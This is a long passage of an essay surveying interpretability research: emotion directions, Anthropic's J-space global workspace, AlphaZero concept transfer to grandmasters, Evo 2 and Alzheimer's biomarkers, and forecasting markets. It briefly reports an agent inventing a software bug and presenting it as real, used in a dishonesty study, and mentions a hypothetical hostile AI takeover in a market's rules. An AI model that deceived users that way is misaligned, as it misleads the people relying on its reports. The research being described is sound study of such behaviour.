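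The directions affect the model's choices as well as describing emotional text. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo rating, as used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that used to win half its comparisons with a rival would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile".

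Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood and didn't find one. The directions tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current words, and the model could retrieve earlier emotions through attention when needed. A classifier trained to find a character's lasting emotion did well on invented dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion. Retrieving emotions this way is unlike having a human mood but much like a novelist's knowledge of a character, a comparison the researchers make.

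Stanford's Luo Lab, which studies the brain, says it is debatable whether a model's emotional computations can teach us about those in biological brains. The lab expects to learn more from the process of analysing a system whose parts can all be inspected.

### The J-space

The most ambitious candidate, the J-space, also comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey later improved. For each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the model's activations that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any moment. The J-space consists of all the points formed by adding together a small number of these directions. It accounts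 for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

Its name for the wider structure comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that all of them can read. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind, and use it for whatever they are doing.

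Gurnee and colleagues identified the J-space using only what the model could say, then tested whether it had the workspace's other properties. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and found "Soccer" in the J-space just before the model named it. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

In a stricter version of the test, the researchers split the model's full representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space, about 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space, that 5% fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the small J-space part controls what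 the model can report.

Much of the model's work happens outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe a test in which the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it kept writing in Spanish. Similarly, the character count stays out of the J-space while the model breaks lines, but "forty" appears there when someone asks the model to count the characters in a 40-character line.

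Another result resembles a finding psychologists already had in the 1980s, that people told not to think of a white bear have trouble keeping it out of mind. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to ignore a topic while copying a sentence, the topic appeared in the J-space more often than when they didn't mention it at all.

The researchers then used the J-space to predict something less obvious. If a model reasons silently with things it might say, teaching it what to say should change how it acts. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the invention as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related directions raised the score back to 0.22.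 The closest older idea is probably Lev Vygotsky's theory from the 1930s that thinking is partly speech turned inward.

The J-space as a whole has an equally clear precursor in Baars's theory, and an earlier one in the "blackboard" programs of the 1970s, in which specialised modules posted partial results where the others could read them. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark because it provides a testable mechanism, but they don't claim that the idea is new. They also have a stake in the theory's success, and exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while Anthropic was revising its paper.

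*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, gives a plainer account. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep intermediate results somewhere, and using the same format for all its circuits is efficient, much as programmers agree on a standard way for parts of a program to exchange data. Nanda finds the evidence for such a working memory overwhelming, but takes no strong view on whether it resembles a global workspace. His group reproduced some of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, though swapping words had a weak effect and the tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thought his group's mistakes or the weaker model might explain the failures.

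The neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls the J-space "an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness" in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026). This is a serious objection to using the J-space to measure consciousness. It is a weaker objection to the claim that models have a working memory, because experiments that test that claim can fail, and some of Nanda's did.

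If there is a new concept here, it probably lies in the differences between the J-space and the brain's workspace. The table combines those that Gurnee and colleagues and Dehaene and Naccache describe:

| | Workspace in the brain | J-space |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | One item at a time in the theory; three or four in working memory | About 25 words, which may amount to about six ideas |
| What sustains it | Loops between brain regions | No loops within a single pass; the model can write text and read it back |
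| Access to the recent past | Fades within seconds | Attention can retrieve stored information from anywhere earlier in the text |
| Physical basis | Probably neurons with long-range connections | Directions spread across ordinary units |
| Sense of self | Hard to separate from the workspace | The workspace exists before training gives the model a point of view |

If later work confirmed that a system can have a workspace without loops or a self, theorists would have to decide whether either was ever essential. This would change an existing abstraction rather than add a new one, much as chemists kept the word "atom" after learning that atoms could be split. Dehaene and Naccache have already suggested that brain researchers ask whether the brain also stores conscious contents as overlapping patterns in shared neurons.

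None of the five candidates clearly meets the market's terms, though only Yudkowsky can decide. The J-space also does little to explain his own example. Models with their J-space suppressed still speak fluently and understand much of what they read, but they get worse at complex reasoning. So whatever lets a model talk like a person is mostly outside the J-space.

### Does finding old ideas mean shallow understanding?

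Yudkowsky argues that the ideas of 2006 were not enough to build a machine that talked like a person, so anyone who finds only those ideas inside a language model has not found what makes it work.

The weak point in this argument is the inference that people who could not build something lacked the idea for it. In 1922 Lewis Fry Richardson published a method of forecasting the weather by solving the equations of the atmosphere step by step. His trial forecast, worked out by hand, was badly wrong. In 1950 a team with one of the first electronic computers made useful forecasts from a simplified version of the same physics. Language models may be similar. Researchers had trained a neural network to predict words by 2003, but with far less text and computing power, and without the transformer design that came in 2017.

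Still, the argument is right that listing a model's parts does not explain how it works. Induction heads, number curves and emotion directions each account for a small part of what a model does, and nobody can yet combine such parts into a program that converses. That would be true whether the parts were old or new, so a lack of new concepts is a poor measure of how shallow the understanding is. The tests of prediction and reconstruction described earlier are better measures.

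Researchers also tend to find what they already have words for. The emotion study could return only the 171 words on its list, and a probe can find only the property its training data is labeled for. The Jacobian lens can label only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to combine. When a method can't detect new concepts, its failure to find any provides no evidence about whether they exist. Even a method with some chance of detecting one provides little evidence when it finds nothing. Someone who thinks a model is 50% likely to contain a useful new concept should lower that estimate only to about 44% after a failed search that had a 20% chance of detecting such a concept if it existed.

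On this argument, networks may contain new concepts that the researchers' tools can't detect. If so, Yudkowsky is right that the researchers' understanding is incomplete.

Another reply is that there may be little new to find, because different minds facing the same problems arrive at the same solutions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems "converge on" a workspace. Emotion concepts are poor evidence for this, since a model could have inherited them from text by people who already had them. The workspace is better evidence, because nobody designed it into the model or trained for it directly, and Nanda's argument from efficiency gives a reason to expect it. But the model still learned from text by people whose minds, if Baars is right, also have a workspace.

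New ideas also look familiar once explained, because people can only explain them in terms they already know. The method for clock arithmetic, which researchers recognised only in retrospect, now seems an obvious use of old formulas. A strict judge can therefore nearly always find a precedent for a discovery. Breeders had chosen which animals to mate for centuries before Darwin, so someone could accurately describe natural selection as a known method in an unexpected place, yet it transformed biology. The highest grade may therefore be too strict a test of whether interpretability matters to science.

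A fairer test would be whether the finding departs from what the closest old idea predicts. The J-space looks mostly old by this test. Dehaene and Naccache noted that human working memory is a bottleneck, and that information enters it abruptly instead of gradually. Anthropic's later analyses found something similar. Holding a concept in mind made the model moderately worse at arithmetic. Early layers represented ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, but it quickly became a single interpretation in later layers. The 1998 brain theory predicted these features of a 2025 model well, which is impressive but leaves less for a new concept to explain.

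### New words for what models represent

If existing words are part of the problem, researchers could invent new ones, as John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They treat interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines whose concepts differ. They add a made-up word to a model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. They used one such word to control the length of a model's answers and another to make its answers more varied.

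Those two words stand for things people already understand, so they show that the method works but not that models have unfamiliar concepts. In a follow-up, the researchers asked models to explain the made-up words. Some explanations contained ordinary words that people would consider unrelated to the made-up ones but that had a similar effect on the model. This is a small sign that a model can group things in ways people don't.

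Nanda's group found a more suggestive case in Qwen. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, so researchers using the Jacobian lens can name more complex ideas in it than in a model with mostly English tokens. Phrases such as 什么意思 ("what meaning") and 这句话 ("this sentence") appeared in the lens output much more often when Qwen processed lines of poetry, crossword clues, puns and gibberish than when it processed Wikipedia text. The group called them "interpretative meta-tokens", because they seem to mark a decision to work out what kind of text this is.

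To test this, the researchers subtracted the phrases' directions while Qwen read "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally recognised the pun, but after the subtraction it praised the egg as a nutritious breakfast. Across several such prompts, it missed the context more often. But the researchers picked the prompts and the examples by hand, and removing the directions more gently had little effect, so the stronger subtraction may have damaged the model. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people notice that they haven't understood something, so the concept isn't new. Still, the tool would probably not have detected it in a model without those tokens.

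Some readings from the lens make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts with no single-word name, or real content that people are failing to recognise. These readings are an obvious place to look for unfamiliar concepts, but also what researchers most want to remove. The improved lens from Ayonrinde and Lindsey filters out tokens it treats as spurious. This makes sense for a monitoring tool, but someone looking for new concepts would want to keep the discarded tokens.

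To test whether a name for one of these readings stood for a real concept, researchers could show people examples of the reading and ask them to predict what the model would do with new text. If they did better than people given only the best description in existing words, the new word would be justified.

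## Whether networks can teach scientists about the natural world

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so most of their knowledge came from people. But AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, and Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, learned from DNA. Such networks might contain knowledge of chess or biology that no person has, and interpretability might be a way to extract it. This is the "microscope AI" that Sharkey and colleagues hoped for. It doesn't depend on finding new concepts of mind, because a network could work entirely by familiar methods and still have learned a fact about genes that biologists don't know.

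### Getting knowledge out of a network

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers find a feature, ideally one that the network relies on for its predictions.
2. They check whether people already know about it, by comparing it with databases or with what experts do.
3. They teach it to someone, or turn it into a simple rule, and see whether that person or rule does better on new cases.
4. They confirm it outside the model, for example with new patients or a laboratory experiment.

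The second step is difficult. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Of 82,525 features, 52.4% matched at least one entry in five biology databases. The other 39,000 or so might include undiscovered biology, but they might also be noise, quirks of the data, or well-known facts missing from those databases.

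The fourth step matters because a network learns about its data, which may differ from nature. *Decode-gLM* describes features for viral DNA in a genome model whose developers had excluded viruses from the training data. The researchers traced the features to contamination in the reference databases. This discovery was useful for anyone who relies on those databases, but biologists learned nothing new about viruses from it.

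A successful extraction could give scientists a new fact (this stretch of DNA came from a virus), a new measurement (this property of blood helps detect a disease) or a new concept that helps them with many cases.

### AlphaZero and the four grandmasters

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search program that explores how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside the network and found many. People already knew these concepts, but AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have copied them. They are therefore better evidence that different learners arrive at the same ideas than anything in a language model.

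Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't. They began with positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's activation space that satisfied

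v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation t steps into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a rejected line. Many directions can meet this condition, so the researchers chose one that used as few of the activation's numbers as possible. If the activations were (2, 5) in the chosen line and (2, 1) in the rejected one, the direction (0, 1) would separate them using only the second number. Such a direction is a candidate for a concept that AlphaZero's preferred plan increases. To find concepts that a plan avoids, the researchers reversed the inequality.

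To test whether each candidate was teachable, they then collected other positions that fitted the same direction and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. A useful concept should help the earlier version on positions it hasn't seen more than training on random positions does. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

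To test for novelty, the researchers compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 dimensions and positions from human games along 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they tried, directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier test, so 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would have passed both. "Novel" here means poorly represented in grandmasters' games, so it could include an idea that a grandmaster knows but avoids because it is too risky against a human opponent.

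Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts, different from the other players', with four puzzles per concept. They first looked for the best move in each puzzle, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

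| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, where a black pawn can chase it away, and only then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible trade at 9 points for 6. Here it leaves White better, though White would be lost if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of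 four afterwards.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. On average they solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the usual formula, applied to their published counts, gives at least 0.3. The improvement is still probably real, though less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

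The cause of the improvement is less clear. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player may simply start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they constantly look for unobvious ideas. To test this, a control group could have studied equally strange AlphaZero moves that shared no concept. The researchers ran a similar control on the student networks, which learned much less from random positions, but they did not run one on the grandmasters.

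Without that control, we can't tell whether interpretability was needed. The players saw only positions and moves, which anyone can get from a strong chess program, and people had already learned from AlphaZero by going through its games by hand. Interpretability added a way to pick out positions that seemed to share an idea. That probably makes for better teaching material, but the study doesn't show how much better.

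The grandmasters learned something closer to a concept than a fact, because it helped them in positions they hadn't seen. Schut and colleagues describe the ideas as known elements in unfamiliar combinations, which puts them in the middle of the three grades of novelty. They also found the ideas hard to put into words without oversimplifying, so other players can't yet learn them from a written rule.

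### What Evo 2 knows about DNA

Evo 2 predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its developers trained it on 9 trillion letters from every domain of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* explains how Goodfire and Arc trained sparse autoencoders on one of its later layers and compared the features with known biology. They found features for:

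- stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and the boundaries between the coding and noncoding parts of a gene
- DNA for RNA molecules that help cells build proteins
- common shapes in the proteins that the DNA codes for, such as helices
- prophages, which are viral genomes that have become part of a bacterium's DNA

Evo 2 learned these without labels, which is impressive, but they are all rediscoveries. The method made this likely, because the researchers looked for features that were more active in DNA containing a known element than elsewhere. Goodfire later found that Evo 2's activations also reflect how bacterial species are related, which biologists had worked out by other means.

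The prophage feature is the most promising source of new biology. It was active in some regions that geNomad, an existing detection program, had not marked as viral, and those regions contained genes typical of prophages. If they are prophages, each is a new fact about a particular genome. The feature was also active on CRISPR spacers, snippets of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections, but biologists had already connected spacers with viruses in 2005. The feature stayed active even when the researchers scrambled the spacers, so it was probably responding to the surrounding sequence.

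In *LAMBDA*, LeAnn Lindsey (not Anthropic's Jack Lindsey), Pershing and colleagues (2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy in others. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing program for finding prophages, scored about 0.79. So a biologist who wants to find prophages should use geNomad, just as someone who wants to detect harmful prompts should use a linear probe.

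The same group also reviewed 305 regions that at least two of its DNA models had flagged but that were missing from the published annotations. It judged 22 of them likely to be prophages and 92 possible. These may be new facts about bacteria, but the group found them by scanning genomes with ordinary classifiers, and it judged each region by its genes, not by laboratory experiments.

Biologists have found uses for Evo 2 that don't involve its features. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, highlights four outside projects, none of which relied on extracted features. One used the model's scores to estimate how variants near a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease affect risk, and another compressed the model into a smaller one for studying how DNA folds. Arc researchers also used a version of Evo 2 to design 285 genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 worked in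 the laboratory.

So far the features have given biologists a new way to label DNA, but no new concept and few if any confirmed new facts. They work on unfamiliar genomes. Evo 2's developers used the gene-structure features to mark up the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. But gene-finding software existed long before Evo 2. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a toolkit that applies sparse autoencoders to genome models, describes its module for this as "an initial step" and not yet a validated tool for discovery.

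### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire went further with Alzheimer's disease by turning what it found in a network into a simple test and trying the test on other patients. The network was Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA and on methylation, chemical tags on DNA that affect which genes are active. Prima Mente had built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from short fragments of DNA that dead cells leave in the blood. It trained the classifier on data from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

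Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer of Pleiades and measured how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most because earlier research had linked methylation, but not fragment length, to Alzheimer's.

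It makes sense that Pleiades represents fragment length. The model learned partly by predicting DNA piece by piece, and *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that it can generate realistic fragments, which requires some information about where a fragment should end. But the disease classifier relied on length surprisingly heavily.

Without using Pleiades, Goodfire then computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, for 2,478 candidates in total. It kept the 11 that were useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data and combined them using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It also built similar classifiers from other kinds of information and tested them all on 25 people from a separate study. The score, of the same kind as in Google DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, measures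 how well a classifier ranks patients above healthy people, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Information used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals are very wide because the sample has only 25 people. If 12 were patients and 13 were healthy, each patient would be in 13 of the 156 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, so moving a single patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the score by 0.08. The intervals for length and methylation also overlap a great deal, so the claim that length works better is plausible but not established.

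Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, which suggests it isn't just detecting brain disease in general. But fragment length could still reflect something other than Alzheimer's, such as how a clinic collected and stored its samples, and Goodfire acknowledges it can't yet rule out such explanations.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a page promoting its work for biology companies, calls this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model adaptable to many tasks). "Major" is premature. The test on the 25 people is not independent confirmation, because Goodfire ran it, and Goodfire described validation in larger groups as still under way.

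If the result holds up, it will provide a new measurement for Alzheimer's but not a new concept, because cancer researchers already use fragment length to look for tumours. The final classifier uses ordinary statistics, so any team that had thought of measuring fragment length in Alzheimer's patients could have built it without a neural network, and the cancer research might have given them the idea. But nobody else seems to have done so systematically, and Goodfire did it because of what it saw in the network. Goodfire calls this "hypothesis triage", using a model to decide which of many possible signals to test first, which is a modest but believable role for interpretability in science.

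### Knowledge that people can't use

People may be unable to learn what a network has learned, even when it is true. The network's predictions might depend on thousands of clues too weak to be worth remembering individually, or on more calculation than anyone can do in their head. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible sign of this in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers this fell to 50–65%. The paper describes the deeper representations as "alien". A more ordinary explanation is that the deeper layers are used to choose a move, which no longer requires a record of who controls the centre.

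The best evidence against this objection is that the four grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero, which plays better than any person. But Schut and colleagues deliberately selected concepts that they could teach to another network, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The grandmasters were also among the strongest players in the world, and even after seeing the solution to one puzzle, one of them called the idea "hard to spot". Someone who has learned the queen sacrifice still has to calculate whether it works in the position on the board, and AlphaZero can calculate far more than any person.

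The Alzheimer's work suggests a way to measure how much useful knowledge people have extracted from a network. Researchers can test the full network and the simple rule they derived from it on the same new patients. If the network scores 0.90, a rule that scores 0.88 captures nearly all of that knowledge, while a score of 0.60 would mean most of it is still only in the network. This test would need far more than 25 patients, because with so few the uncertainty would be larger than most differences in score worth measuring.

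People can also benefit from what a network has learned without extracting that knowledge. Arc's researchers could see that 16 of Evo 2's viruses worked without knowing which rules the model had followed. Knowing that they worked may be enough for someone developing a treatment, but it doesn't explain why the other 269 failed.

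## Surveys, markets and base rates as forecasts

Eric Ho of Goodfire predicted that people would fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with him by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Most of the AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey question doubted that users would be able to know an AI system's true reasons by 2028. Gao has opened a betting market on whether researchers will fully interpret a model at the level of GPT-2 by 2028.

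These forecasts predict different achievements, so their average would be meaningless. Ho gave no probability in that prediction, and "fully decode" could refer to several standards of success. Surveys and markets do give probabilities, though one of the best-known figures depends on eight people and a few hundred units of play money.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023 Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choice, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand. Of the 912 who answered, only 20% thought this more likely than not. The median answer was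 "unlikely", which covered probabilities from 10% to 40%.

This forecast is about models explaining themselves to users. A respondent could expect mechanistic interpretability to succeed in the laboratory and still answer "unlikely" because companies might not give users the results. Another could expect training to make models describe their reasons accurately without anyone understanding the networks in detail, although researchers would still need a way to check the descriptions. The 20% figure is therefore only indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability, and most respondents probably worked on other parts of AI.

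The survey also asked a similar question about 2043, and the median respondent gave an even chance that "at least some" of the best systems would by then be trustworthy in explaining their actions. The question for 15 years earlier covered typical systems, so the apparent large improvement between the two answers doesn't give a reliable rate of progress. Respondents might have given different answers even if both questions had been about the same year.

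The form of a question can greatly change the forecasts people give. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and asked others for the probability that it would do so within fixed numbers of years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. The question about true reasons also fixed the year, so it may have drawn more pessimistic answers than a request for a date would have. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate forecasts.

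Researchers also change their minds quickly. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. A similar group surveyed in 2019 put the date at 2034, 25 years earlier. The 2023 survey came before circuit tracing, OpenAI's sparse circuits and natural language autoencoders, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers would say now, though still a useful record of what they believed then.

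### Newer panels

The most regular source of newer forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises highlights from the late-2025 survey. The highlights cover programming tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but not interpretability.

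The panel's record on those subjects still helps show how far to trust such forecasts. The median expert expected the best AI model to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. But one reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. On a test this small, a difference of two or three problems can make a forecast wrong by years.

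Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, however. When people predicted AI progress in 2025 for an AI Digest survey, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Raising every forecast because of the programming test would have made the one for public attention less accurate.

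A later LEAP survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. METR, which runs the benchmark, added a result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model while the survey was still open, so late respondents could use evidence that others didn't have.

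All these forecasters could start from a series of past scores, but interpretability has no such series. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes a lack of standard evaluation and methods that use incompatible metrics. A forecaster extending a trend has to choose what to count, and what is easy to count may not matter much. On Metaculus, another forecasting site, the question *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* covers 2021 through 2026, and the median of 75 forecasters was about 7,000. Anyone can check that forecast by searching a database, but a field could publish 7,000 papers without coming much closer to understanding a large model.

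### Markets with eight traders

A prediction market is meant to improve forecasts by having people bet on them. On Manifold, a share in an outcome pays one unit of play money, called mana (Ṁ), if the outcome happens. If shares cost Ṁ0.33 and you think the outcome has a 50% chance, you can expect to profit by buying, and your purchase will raise the price. The price should therefore combine what all the traders know, provided enough of them care.

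Manifold's market on whether researchers have solved mechanistic interpretability for GPT-2 stands at 33% and closes in 2055. Eight traders have exchanged a total of Ṁ425. New users get Ṁ1,000, so one newcomer could bet more than all eight combined. The market stood at 36% when it had six traders, and such a small change could easily reflect one person's mood.

The market can only resolve YES or stay open, a problem that more traders wouldn't fix. Suppose you are certain that it will resolve YES in 2055, but could earn 5% a year by betting on something else. A payment of Ṁ1 in 29 years is worth only 1/1.05²⁹, or about Ṁ0.24, to you today, so you would sell at 33% despite your certainty. Someone equally certain of failure is worse off, because NO never pays out and they can profit only by selling their shares later. Manifold has sometimes lent traders mana against their bets, which lets them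 use it elsewhere while they wait, but the market still has no date on which it would resolve NO.

The market on interpretability revenue, the one that contained Nabeshima's test, has a firmer deadline, since it concerns income in 2028. But two copies of the page show how easily its price moves:

| Largest annual revenue of one company | 15 traders, Ṁ620 traded | 16 traders, Ṁ722 traded |
|---|---|---|
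| Under $100,000 | 15% | 4% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 18% | 14% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 25% | 17% |
| $10 million to $100 million | 22% | 34% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 12% | 25% |
| Over $1 billion | 8% | 5% |

On Manifold, the probability of at least $10 million rose from 42% with 15 traders to 64% with 16, after only Ṁ102 of further trading, about a tenth of a new user's allowance. The later traders may have known something about Goodfire's sales, or one person may have acted on a hunch.

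Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was based on a list of problems that Nanda had published in December 2022 as suggestions for other researchers. When the market opened in July 2023, a shared online table listed 12 of the 200 as having existing work. By the start of 2025 the number was 29, or 14.5%, which the market's creator rounded down to 14% for the final result.

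Despite the market's title, the 14% counts problems with any listed work, whether or not they were solved. A failed attempt would therefore count, while a complete solution would be missed if nobody added it to the table. The market's creator also found a problem in one version of the table that was missing from the other. Between July 2023 and January 2025, the number of problems with listed work grew by about one a month. At that rate, the other 171 would take another 14 years, but the rate could just as easily reflect how often people update the table.

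With 789 traders, Yudkowsky's market on new concepts avoids the shortage of traders, but his personal judgement decides the result. Having hundreds of traders doesn't make an important question less dependent on one person's judgement, or correct a precise rule that measures the wrong thing.

### What Gao's market is for

Gao announced his own market in *leogao's shortform*, a thread of his short posts. A reader asked how he would resolve it if a hostile AI took over the world and then solved interpretability for itself. Gao hadn't considered this, because he thought AI that powerful was extremely unlikely by 2028, but he proposed some rules:

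- If researchers succeed with a great deal of help from AI assistants, the answer is YES.
- If AI kills everyone before 2028, the market resolves N/A, or perhaps NO.
- If people make advanced AI safe without interpretability before 2028, and solve interpretability only afterwards, the market resolves N/A.

An N/A resolution cancels the bets and returns everyone's mana, so a sensible trader ignores that outcome. Suppose traders put the chance of YES at 10%, NO at 70% and N/A at 20%. The price should then be 10/(10 + 70), or 12.5%, although they think success is only 10% likely. The gap is small here, but it would grow if traders began to think that AI might transform the world before 2028.

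Gao said he cared about the market because it showed whether people believed ambitious interpretability was a good research direction. Another commenter disagreed with using it this way. They doubted anyone would have a fully understandable model by 2028, but expected the work to produce useful ideas anyway. Sparse autoencoders, for example, depend on assumptions about how networks arrange their activations, and a thorough study of a small network could show which of them are wrong.

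Gao replied that a market needs a "bright red line" somewhere, and invited the commenter to make a different market on whatever they cared about. The commenter, who didn't care about markets, was worried that people who expect attempts at full understanding to fail use that expectation as a reason not to try.

The commenter's argument is stronger. The price of Gao's market is an estimate of the chance of complete success by a certain date, but the value of the research also depends on how much success would be worth and what researchers would gain even if they fell short. A project with a 5% chance of producing something worth 100 units has a higher expected value (5 units) than one with a 90% chance of producing something worth 3 units (2.7 units). Gao uses the same reasoning to defend ambitious interpretability. A low price would be bad news mainly for people whose plans require full understanding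 by 2028.

### Casper's predictions

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made forecasts specific enough to check within weeks. On 5 May 2024, he listed ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do and gave a probability for each. He reviewed the list in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) when the paper came out later that month.

He had given three results probabilities of 80% to 99%, including that people would look at what activated the features and find it coherent. All three happened, but researchers had published similar results before. He had given the other seven probabilities of 5% to 25%, including finding and fixing a harmful behaviour and detecting unusual inputs. None of those seven happened.

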